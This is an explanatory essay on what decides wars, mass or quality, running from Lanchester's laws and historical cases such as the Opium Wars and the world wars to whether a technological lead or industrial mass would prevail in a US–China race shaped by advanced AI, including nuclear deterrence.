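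A richer country can still lose a war, partly for political reasons. *On the Economic Mechanics of Warfare* (Vandenbroucke 2024) adds a limit on casualties to Lanchester's equations with replacements. If the richer country has a low limit, it may ask for peace while on course to win, as Japan hoped the United States would. The model also implies that a government fighting an unpopular war should commit more to it, because a stronger force destroys the enemy sooner and loses fewer people. This holds only if both sides use aimed fire, so that extra troops do not give the enemy easier targets.

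### Better arms and more resources, counted separately

Hariri and Wingender come closer to testing mass against quality directly. They score each country by how many of 29 weapons, or more advanced replacements, it had adopted. Attackers with better arms than their targets won 89 per cent of their wars, compared with 50 per cent for attackers with worse arms.

They then added CINC, which mostly measures mass. Their estimates imply these chances of victory for the attacker:

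| Attacker's advantage | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| Higher CINC only | 67% |
| Better arms only | 72% |
| Both | 96% |

On these figures, better arms and greater resources helped about equally. The five-point difference between them is well within the margin of error. Attackers that adopted new weapons faster than their targets during the war also won more often.

The scores show which kinds of weapon a country had, but not how many it had or how well its crews used them. They also leave out warships and missiles. The calculation adds the effects of the two advantages, whereas Biddle's simulations of the Gulf War suggest that each can make the other more valuable. Both advantages are also hard to separate from wealth. Countries with above-average GDP per person adopted new weapons four to six years sooner than poorer ones. The advantage of better arms remains after controlling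 for GDP, but GDP figures exist for only 67 of the 103 wars.

### The Opium Wars

Beckley's clearest example of the trouble with measuring power by mass is China's defeat by Britain in the Opium Wars. In 1839 Chinese officials seized and destroyed opium belonging to British merchants, and Britain sent a fleet. China's army had about 800,000 men on paper, but most were scattered across the country as garrisons and police. Britain never had more than about 20,000 men in China. In 1842 British warships and steamers went up the Yangtze and blocked the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing, and China accepted British terms.

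When the second war began in 1856, the Chinese government was already fighting the Taiping Rebellion, one of the deadliest civil wars in history. In 1860, a British and French force of under 20,000 captured Beijing.

Beckley argues that China's size brought costs as well as output. Its peasants ate most of what they grew, and its government needed most of its soldiers to keep order. Angus Maddison's older estimates for 1850, in dollars at 1990 prices, show how much difference this makes:

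| | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Population (millions) | 412 | 27 |
| GDP ($ billion) | 247 | 63 |
| GDP per person ($) | 600 | 2,330 |
| GDP in billions times GDP per person | about 148,000 | about 148,000 |

China's GDP was almost four times Britain's. Multiplying each country's GDP by its GDP per person makes the two roughly equal. On the same estimates, China would have been somewhat ahead in 1839, when British incomes were lower. The example therefore supports Beckley's criticism of GDP better than it supports his replacement measure. Estimates of Chinese income this long ago are rough, and a small revision could put either country ahead.

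Britain's remaining advantage came from better technology and mobility by sea. Its gunboats outclassed anything China had, and its fleet could choose where to attack while Chinese troops had to march overland to meet it.

### Two rival measures of power

*Bread Before Guns or Butter* (Anders, Fariss and Markowitz 2020) introduced surplus domestic product, which subtracts the cost of subsistence from GDP. For countries as poor as China and Britain were in 1850, the result depends heavily on the estimate of that cost. At $400 a person, China has a surplus of $82 billion and Britain $52 billion. At $500, China's surplus falls to $41 billion and Britain's to $50 billion. Britain's surplus becomes larger than China's at about $480.

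Mark Souva's *Material Military Power* (2023) estimates the armed strength that countries already had from 1865 to 2019, rather than the resources they could turn into weapons. This should suit a short war such as the 1991 Gulf War, but it would be a worse guide to a long one. In 1940 the United States had barely started to rearm, so a measure of existing forces would have missed most of its eventual strength. Surplus domestic product would have reflected that potential, but not how long the country would take to turn it into weapons.

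Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the standard ratio of two countries' capabilities predicted the outcomes of disputes no better than guessing. They got better predictions by using machine learning to combine the same underlying data more flexibly. Their finding does not necessarily contradict Beckley's 64 per cent for CINC, because Beckley asks which side won and so needs disputes that had a winner. Many disputes end without one, and a ratio of strength is a poor guide to when that will happen.

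### Why richer countries fielded more

The world wars, which Beckley's sample leaves out, are Harrison's subject. He compared each country's GDP per person before the war with how far it shifted its economy towards the war in the first full year of fighting. Across 14 cases from the two wars, a few factors account for more than four-fifths of the variation:

- Doubling GDP per person went with an extra shift of about 19 per cent of GDP.
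- An ocean between a country and the fighting reduced the shift by about 18 per cent of GDP.
- The Soviet Union shifted about 32 per cent of GDP more than its income would suggest.

Fourteen cases are few for this kind of calculation, and the last figure measures only how far one country departed from the pattern, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Richer countries put a larger share of their people into the armed forces and gave each soldier more equipment. Their wartime economies also grew faster, although Harrison cannot say how much of that was due to wealth, because the richest countries were also the furthest from the fighting.

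The Allies grew stronger in the First World War when Russia dropped out of their coalition and the United States joined it in 1917, even though their population advantage shrank. The population of the Allied great powers fell from 2.2 times that of Germany and Austria-Hungary to 1.6 times, while their combined output rose from 1.8 times the enemy's to 2.5 times.

Britain's empire shows the same thing on a larger scale. Its colonies, not counting self-governing dominions such as Canada and Australia, had 380 million people in 1913, who produced about as much as Britain's 46 million. Harrison thinks Britain could mobilise hardly any of that output, because most of it was needed to keep people alive and colonial governments were bad at collecting taxes. He overstates this when he says India's resources were not mobilised "in any meaningful sense", since India sent more than a million men overseas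 in the First World War. But he is right that Britain depended much more on trade with the United States and Canada.

Wealth also made mistakes less damaging. In June 1917 a German minister complained that half-finished factories stood idle for lack of coal and workers. In March 1942 American officers warned of guns without sights and ships delayed by a lack of steel plate. Both countries had started more factories than they could supply. The waste helped push Germany's economy into decline, but in the United States it was a minor loss during an enormous expansion.

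Harrison adds, however, that rich countries needed time to turn their wealth into weapons. Distance also weakened their war effort, though much less in the Second World War, when the United States mobilised as hard as countries near the front.

### When efficiency becomes mass

In Vandenbroucke's model, each country spends a fixed share of GDP on weapons, and GDP per person plays no part. Harrison's results suggest that the share itself depends on income. Let Y be a country's GDP and P its population, and suppose that the share it can devote to war is proportional to GDP per person, or k × Y ÷ P, where k is a constant. Its spending on the war is then

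(k × Y ÷ P) × Y = k × Y² ÷ P

Apart from the constant, this is GDP times GDP per person. Beckley's measure therefore makes sense as an estimate of how much a country can spend on war, not only as a rough discount for poverty.

The assumption of proportionality fits Harrison's data only roughly. For a European country in the First World War, his equation implies a first-year shift of about 13 per cent of GDP at an income of $3,000 a person and 32 per cent at $6,000. Doubling income therefore multiplies the shift by about two and a half instead of two. The shift shrinks quickly below $3,000 and almost disappears at $2,000.

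Suppose two countries have the same GDP, but one has half as many people. By this reasoning, the less populous country can spend twice as much on weapons. If weapons cost the same in both countries, it can build twice as many. In a long war under the square law, this more efficient country would then win by mass unless its rival's weapons were at least four times as good. American production in the Second World War worked much like this. High output per worker let the United States build more ships and aircraft than any other country and still design better ones.

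Long production runs in turn made factories more efficient. Governments had to choose between mass and efficiency mainly when they had a fixed sum to spend, as Germany did when choosing between Panthers and Panzer IVs.

The Soviet Union is the main exception. It equipped its ground and air forces about as generously as countries with two or three times its income did, which gave it mass without efficiency for as long as the war lasted. Its civilians suffered great hardship as a result.

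Harrison warns against applying his pattern outside 1914 to 1945. Before then, most people were too poor for governments to tax them heavily enough for total war. Since then, nuclear weapons have let a small rich country or a large poor one acquire devastating force for a few billion dollars. Federle and colleagues' study of commodity windfalls suggests that money still helped countries in disputes after 1977, but almost all of those disputes were far smaller than a war between great powers.

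## Which pattern fits a race shaped by advanced AI

Harrison's figures come from two wars in which people worked in every factory and flew nearly every aircraft. Advanced AI could change that. Most of the research on this question concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, or superintelligence, which would do it far better than anyone. Researchers disagree about who would gain most from such systems: the country with the best ones, the country with the most factories, or the country that uses them most widely. Some think it depends on how fast rivals can catch up. They all draw on history, but they use different examples.

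### How far ahead the United States is

The United States and China lead the race, and American companies have the strongest models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested a leading Chinese model in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the best American models (*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, 2026).

The gap between Chinese and US models seemed to narrow over the summer. Chinese models trailed by 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures reported in ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

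At the end of that month the testing firm Artificial Analysis made its index harder by adding more real software engineering and scientific research tasks. The Chinese entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (祁瑞峰, 2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, or 28 per cent less. The Kimi model fell from fourth in the world on the old version of the index to twelfth on the new one.

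A gap in percentage points therefore depends heavily on how hard the test is. The lag in months is easier to interpret. Epoch AI, a research group cited by Qi, found that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, and at times by only four. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that the lag could reach nine. Seven to nine months is a reasonable estimate for models that both sides have released, but it does not measure the gap in weapons.

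### A technological lead decides

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for a technological lead in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He cites the Gulf War as an example of the advantage that a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology gives. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Each year would then bring at least ten years of progress, and a country two or three years ahead in AI would be 20 to 30 years ahead in weapons. He thinks a lead of months might be sufficient if AI improves itself fast enough.

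On present figures, the lead is too short for this. At ten times the old pace, an eight-month lead would equal less than seven years of earlier progress, about the low end of the American lead in computers in the 1980s. For it to equal 20 years, progress would have to be 30 times as fast as before. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, according to Qi. METR thinks the main reason is probably the company's use of AI in its own research. At that rate, an eight-month lead equals about 15 months of earlier progress in AI models.

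The Gulf War is also a weaker precedent than Aschenbrenner suggests. He writes that the coalition barely matched Iraq in numbers, but later estimates of Iraqi strength suggest that the coalition had the larger force. If Biddle is right, the coalition's weapons did so much damage partly because Iraqi troops made basic mistakes. Aschenbrenner's other example is an Iranian attack on Israel with about 300 missiles, nearly all of which Israel and its allies shot down. But in 2026, American forces used about half their Patriot interceptors in 39 days against Iran.

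The coalition's lead in 1991 was in weapons that factories had already built and crews had trained with for years. An AI that invents a better missile gives its owner only a design. Suppose a rival obtains a comparable design after a lag L, and each side then needs some time to build the weapon in quantity and train people to use it. The leader has the better weapon to itself for

L + (rival's build time) − (leader's build time)

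If a rival lags by eight months and both sides take equally long to build a weapon, the leader gets eight months of superiority. But if the leader needs three years to build it and the rival needs two, the rival fields it four months earlier. Three years is not an unusual delay for the United States. The Patriots it ordered in 2026 will start to arrive in May 2029, and even the LUCAS, a copy of a simple drone, took 18 months to get through the purchasing system.

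Aschenbrenner could reply that some weapons need no factories. He expects superhuman hacking to disable much of an enemy's forces, which would reduce the leader's build time to almost nothing. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research institute, are less sure that AI will favour cyber attackers. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, they think AI could help defenders more in the long run by writing code with fewer flaws, although AI systems would themselves become targets. But armed forces run a great deal of old software, and a country with much better AI might find the flaws in it before the owner could replace it, so hacking is the most plausible way for a short lead to matter.

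*The LLM Mirage* (2026) raises a different objection. It argues that the most important military uses of AI are narrow programs that recognise targets, combine sensor data or plan flight paths, which do not need the largest models. Evidence from Ukraine's drones supports this for current weapons. The objection is less effective against Aschenbrenner, who is mainly interested in using AI to invent new weapons.

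### Twice the GDP and 30 years of technology

Two researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, make a related claim in its January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill suggest that a country with twice its rival's GDP could have 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance.

The reasoning probably starts from a figure that Davidson used in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), also for Forethought. Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. A country with half its rival's output would therefore need about 30 years of normal growth to reach the rival's current size, and on this reasoning its technology is also about 30 years behind.

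That holds only if output and technology grow together. A country that doubles its output by building a second copy of every factory has twice the mass but the same technology, though it would probably learn something from the extra production. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, cite an estimate that output across a whole economy has to double about three times to halve costs, so one doubling cuts costs by about a fifth. A cut of that size normally takes about 23 years if productivity grows by 1 per cent a year, or about 12 years if it grows by 2 per cent.

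The historical evidence for the claim is weaker. The American economy was about twice the size of the Soviet one in the 1980s, but the United States led by seven to twelve years in computers and only slightly in tanks and missiles. China's GDP was nearly four times Britain's around the time of the Opium Wars, but its weapons were far worse.

The claim works better for two countries on the same growth path when one is a doubling of output ahead of the other. If output doubled every year after AGI, the leader would have 30 years' worth of technology that its rival would not get for another year. This is Aschenbrenner's argument again, and it has the same problem with build times. In a long conventional war, the leader might not need the better technology. If both countries spent the same share of GDP on weapons of the same quality and price, the leader, with twice the GDP, would build twice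 as many and be four times as strong under the square law.

### Mass decides

Davidson and Hadshar describe an industrial explosion, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories. They expect it to start later and go more slowly than rapid improvement in AI itself, because physical work is more varied than desk work and there is less data on how people do it. A company can also run millions of copies of a new AI model at once, but needs years to build millions of robots.

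In the first stage, AI directs human workers through phones and sensors. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would double the output of individual workers by bringing them closer to the level of the best workers, triple the output of firms by running them better, and double the number of manual workers as AI took over office jobs. Together, these changes would increase output about tenfold. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, and Davidson and Hadshar guess that self-replicating robots could double in about one. The last stage is nanotechnology, which would use machines so small that their number might double in days, as that of fruit flies can.

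The tenfold estimate looks high for a country at war or in a hurry. The Soviet tank plant in Gorky cut the hours it needed to build a T-34 by 70 per cent, a little more than a threefold gain, but this took almost four years on a single product. Soviet industry as a whole stayed at less than a third of American productivity for most of six decades, though its managers knew better methods existed. Some of the difference between good and bad firms comes from their equipment, which AI advice would not replace.

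The estimate of yearly doubling has some separate support. In Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, the physicist Damon Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to work out how fast an economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. He gets a doubling time of about a year, even with heavy regulation.

Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each. After five and a quarter years there would be 512 times as many robots, compared with 38 times as many if the number had kept doubling once a year.

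In their podcast, Davidson and MacAskill ask whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the race in industry. The Soviet Union, which outbuilt a richer Germany in 1942, is the obvious precedent. China is the candidate today. Aschenbrenner notes that in a decade it added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. Qi thinks its huge manufacturing sector could also provide robot-training data that American companies cannot get.

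Whether a larger industrial base outweighs a head start depends on how fast robots multiply. Suppose a rival starts its industrial explosion eight months after the leader, but with four times as much industry, and both then grow at the same constant rate.

| Time for robots to double | Rival's robots for each one of the leader's |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 |
| 6 months | 1.6 |
| 3 months | 0.6 |
| 1 month | 0.02 |

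The leader's eight-month head start and the rival's larger industrial base cancel out if robots double every four months. The rival stays ahead if growth is slower, and the leader moves ahead if it is faster. If Davidson, Hadshar and Binder are right about the first few years, a country with a large industrial base could start late without falling behind. If growth later speeds up as they expect, the early years matter even more, because a rival that is still behind when doublings take weeks will find it very hard to catch up.

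The later history of the Soviet Union is the main reason to doubt the argument from mass. Its planners could add factories, but they could not make managers replace old machines or give up outdated products, and growth faded. An AI might plan an economy better than they did, but the best AI would then be worth more than the extra factories. The country that had it would also design better robots, so its number of robots would double faster than its rival's, and the table above would overstate the value of the rival's head start in industry.

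### 300 jets against 950 drones

The choice between quantity and quality is another of the four competitions in the RAND report. As ScienceBlog describes the example, 300 advanced autonomous jets can each destroy nine enemy aircraft for every jet lost, and they face 950 cheaper drones. The two laws from the start of this history give opposite results:

| | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the jets | 9 × 300² = 810,000 | 9 × 300 = 2,700 |
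| Strength of the drones | 950² = 902,500 | 950 |
| Winner | drones, with about 304 left | jets, with about 194 left |

ScienceBlog's claim that the swarm wins "every time" is true only under the square law. With the exponent of 0.7 that Hartley found in real battles, jets outnumbered by this much would need to be only 2.2 times as good as the drones. Aircraft also fight largely with missiles, which Lanchester's equations describe poorly.

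The ratio of nine comes from the Me 262 jet and the American P-51, and the RAND researchers suggest that it is about the best any side could manage against an advanced opponent. Under the square law, a threefold advantage in numbers would offset it. Figures from the US Navy's historians imply a ratio of 5.4, which a 2.3-fold advantage would offset. But the Allies beat the Me 262 by catching it on the ground or as it landed, rather than by sending three times as many fighters into an open battle. The jet also often had no fuel.

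The argument about cost is stronger. China's crewed J-20 costs an estimated 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter like the American XQ-58 Valkyrie. At those prices, the 950 drones in the example cost as much as 202 jets, so under the square law the drone side wins while spending a third less than the jet side. Under the linear law, it would need nine times as many drones as jets and would have to spend almost twice as much as the jet side.

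AI also removes the limit that ruined Japan's air force, its supply of skilled pilots. A country can build robot aircraft in peacetime, store them for years like missiles and use them all at once. Japan's new pilots were much worse than those it had lost, but every copy of a program flies equally well, so an air force could expand quickly without losing skill. Because programs can be copied, a better one improves every aircraft that can run it, and the side with the most aircraft gains the most from each improvement.

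### Diffusion decides

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks governments pay too much attention to who invents a technology. In a 2022 Stanford HAI interview, *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race*, he argues that great powers rise by spreading general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use, throughout their economies.

His main case is the United States between 1870 and 1914. Britain, France and Germany were ahead of it in science and built very sophisticated machine tools, but American firms used such tools in far more industries to make interchangeable parts. This raised productivity until the United States had the world's leading economy.

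Ding attributes the difference to how each country trained its engineers and connected them to industry. Britain trained too few engineers. Germany trained many, but taught them theory and kept them apart from industry. The United States passed the Morrill Act, which funded a university in every state to teach practical subjects, including engineering. Within a few decades, the number of universities grew from under 20 to more than 100. Private bodies such as the Franklin Institute linked engineers in different industries. American firms also agreed on common standards sooner than German firms did.

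The Cold War fits Ding's account well. Soviet scientists understood computers, and Soviet factories had plenty of machine tools, but neither did much for productivity in the rest of the economy. Other explanations of America's rise are harder to rule out, because the United States also had cheap land, abundant coal and iron, and a very large home market, and we cannot tell from a single case how much its engineers added.

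For AI, Ding's view does not clearly favour either country. He thinks American standards, which companies set, are more likely to spread useful technology than Chinese ones, which the government sets before it knows enough. He also finds that American universities and firms often do AI research together. But DW, the German broadcaster, reported in mid-2026 that Chinese firms had concentrated on dozens of open models built with "good enough" technology. Anyone can download and adapt such models, which is what a country would want if diffusion mattered more than leading at the frontier. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* is close to Ding's position and calls the competition a "diffusion marathon".

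Ding expected AI's economic effects to be slow. Britain's new process for making wrought iron, from the late 1700s, contributed little to British economic growth until about 1815. By analogy, he thought the AI advances of the 2010s might take four decades to raise national productivity. He noted that only 3 per cent of American firms were adopting AI in 2018, but that was four years before ChatGPT.

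AI might spread faster than earlier technologies because it can help people adopt it. A factory that wanted machine tools in 1890 had to find an engineer who understood them, but one that wants AI in 2026 can ask an AI how to use it. If the shortage of skilled people caused most of the delay in the past, the delay could be much shorter this time, though new machines, wiring and buildings would still take just as long to build.

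Ding explains economic power, which a country can have for decades without much military strength. The United States had the world's largest economy well before 1914 and was still barely armed in 1940. It could wait to arm because it was far from its enemies and had allies who fought first.

### When a lead lasts

Ding assumes that AI will behave like earlier technologies. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), examines when it would not. Its model has two economies that differ in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware and capital they have. Better AI leads to wider use, which produces data and income, and the income pays for more hardware. At the same time, the follower copies the leader and catches up.

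A much simpler version, with a single gap, shows why the outcome can go either way. Let g be the size of the lead, f the rate at which it feeds on itself, and d the rate at which copying wears it down. Then

dg/dt = (f − d) × g

If the lead starts at 10 per cent and f exceeds d by 0.2 a year, the lead grows to about 74 per cent in ten years. If d exceeds f by 0.2 a year, the lead shrinks to about 1.4 per cent over the same period.

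Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions and found both outcomes. A lead could become permanent even if AI never learned to improve itself, because income from using it could pay for hardware that the follower could not match. The follower did much better if it acted while the gap was small. Once AI was improving itself rapidly, the follower could do little to change the outcome. The model assumes that AGI can replace human workers perfectly and that countries can use it reliably, so it leaves out accidents and loss of control. It can show that a permanent lead is possible, but not how likely one is.

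Davidson's 2025 essay considers the extreme case, in which one country outgrows the rest of the world. If AI lets an economy turn its output into more labour, its growth rate may rise as it gets bigger. He illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the economy's starting size and k is a constant. Suppose one economy starts 25 per cent larger than another. With ordinary growth at equal rates it would stay 25 per cent larger. Under this equation it is 50 per cent larger by the time it has doubled, 3.5 times as large once it has grown tenfold, and 26 times as large once it has grown a hundredfold.

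Davidson then weakens the argument. Countries that trade with one another grow as a group, so the leader needs more than half of world GDP to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter, but he points out that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. But no country can make everything it needs, and cutting off trade would reduce output at first, perhaps to a third of its previous level.

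Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading. The objection he finds most convincing is that other countries would copy the technology. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. For example, an American AI might teach workers in Germany to build robots in German factories, and the robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales its own companies wanted to make.

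Britain's experience supports his doubts. It had the largest industrial lead in history and freely sold machinery and know-how abroad, and by 1913 it made less than half as much steel as Germany. The Soviet Union fell further behind in computers partly because it kept its own engineers at home and foreign firms out. China has traded and studied abroad on a scale the Soviet Union never allowed, so it is unlikely to fall behind in the same way.

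Qi thinks the balance may now be shifting towards lasting leads. American companies are making their models harder to copy, while those models speed up the companies' own research. He adds that the evidence does not yet show a lasting difference in speed. The size of the lag supports this, since it was about eight months in April and may reach nine, a change well within its past range of error.

### The five conditions in a race with AI

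AI could change all five of the conditions on which the earlier cases differed.

| | Favours a technological lead | Favours industrial mass |
|---|---|---|
| Length | weeks | years |
| Quality gap | large, in weapons already in service | small, or only in designs |
| Rival's response | takes years | takes months |
| Better weapon in quantity | software, or simple to build | needs scarce parts or long training |
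| Attacks on factories | leader can destroy the rival's | neither side can, or neither dares |

AI models are much easier to copy than earlier inventions. A company can train its model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. According to Qi, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that teams linked to three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic later described a larger effort and tightened its controls. The Chinese companies have not confirmed the details.

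Stealing an AI model would be faster still, because a spy who copied its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would have the finished product. The Soviet Union had the stolen design of the plutonium bomb in 1945 but still had to produce the plutonium. A thief would still need chips and electricity to run the model on a large scale, and American export controls limit China's supply of the best chips. If companies kept their strongest models for their own use, rivals could not train on the models' answers but might try harder to steal the models.

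Physical weapons will probably remain slower to copy, since even the quickest countries in Hariri and Wingender's data took years. AI engineers could shorten the design work, but they would do less to speed up making rocket motors, pouring concrete or testing missiles, at least until robots did much of that work too. Simple weapons gain most from faster design, as Ukraine's drone makers have shown by changing designs within weeks.

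Advanced AI could make existing stocks of weapons either obsolete or more effective. A new AI-designed weapon might make a whole fleet obsolete, as the Dreadnought did. But AI is partly software, and a software update can improve weapons already in service, much as a guidance kit improves an old bomb. A country with a million drones that can accept updates would gain more than one with ten thousand. Weapons that depend on networks are easier to hack, though.

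The United States has lost part of the protection that distance gave its factories, because Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that American AI companies use and is within range of Chinese missiles. A war over the island could stop the supply of new chips, though American firms could keep using the ones they already had. American missiles can reach China's factories but are in short supply after the war with Iran.

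The trailing side is less than a year behind, and weapons take several years to build, so present conditions are closer to the battleship race than to the Gulf War. An American breakthrough might devalue many older weapons on both sides, and the side with more spare factories would then have the better chance of replacing them. The comparison with the battleship race would be weaker if an attack could work through software alone, or if robot production doubled in weeks instead of years.

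### Nuclear weapons limit both patterns

Neither pattern would be likely to play out fully against a country with nuclear weapons. A side losing a war of attrition could threaten to use them before its factories stopped producing, and so could a side facing sudden defeat by better technology. Nuclear weapons protected the Soviet Union from attack in the 1980s, even though it was far behind in electronics.

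Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome this. In his view, better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Producing interceptors on that scale would reverse the cost balance of the 1960s, when protecting most of its industry would have cost the United States more than adding missiles cost the Soviet Union.

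But the attack would have to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has 500 nuclear weapons and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying or intercepting each one, independently of the others. The chance of stopping them all is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent, and on average five get through. At 99.9 per cent, the chance of stopping them all rises to about 61 per cent, but few governments would accept a four-in-ten chance of losing at least one city. In practice the outcomes would not be independent. A new sensor might expose every submarine at once, or a mistake in the plan might spare all of them, and the attacker could not run a full test beforehand.

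The defender could also use AI to hide. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND researchers imagine "fog of war machines" that would coordinate decoys, false radio traffic and movements timed for when no satellite was overhead. They note that combining data from many sensors belongs to a class of problems that no known method can always solve quickly. That limit applies to the hardest cases, and real ones may be easier. Their simpler point, that even a superintelligent system cannot analyse information it does not have, is more persuasive.

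A country that expected to lose its deterrent would have reasons to act beforehand. It could build more warheads, put its missiles on higher alert, or attack the data centres and chip factories behind its rival's lead. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its nuclear monopoly, but a country about to lose its only protection might take greater risks.
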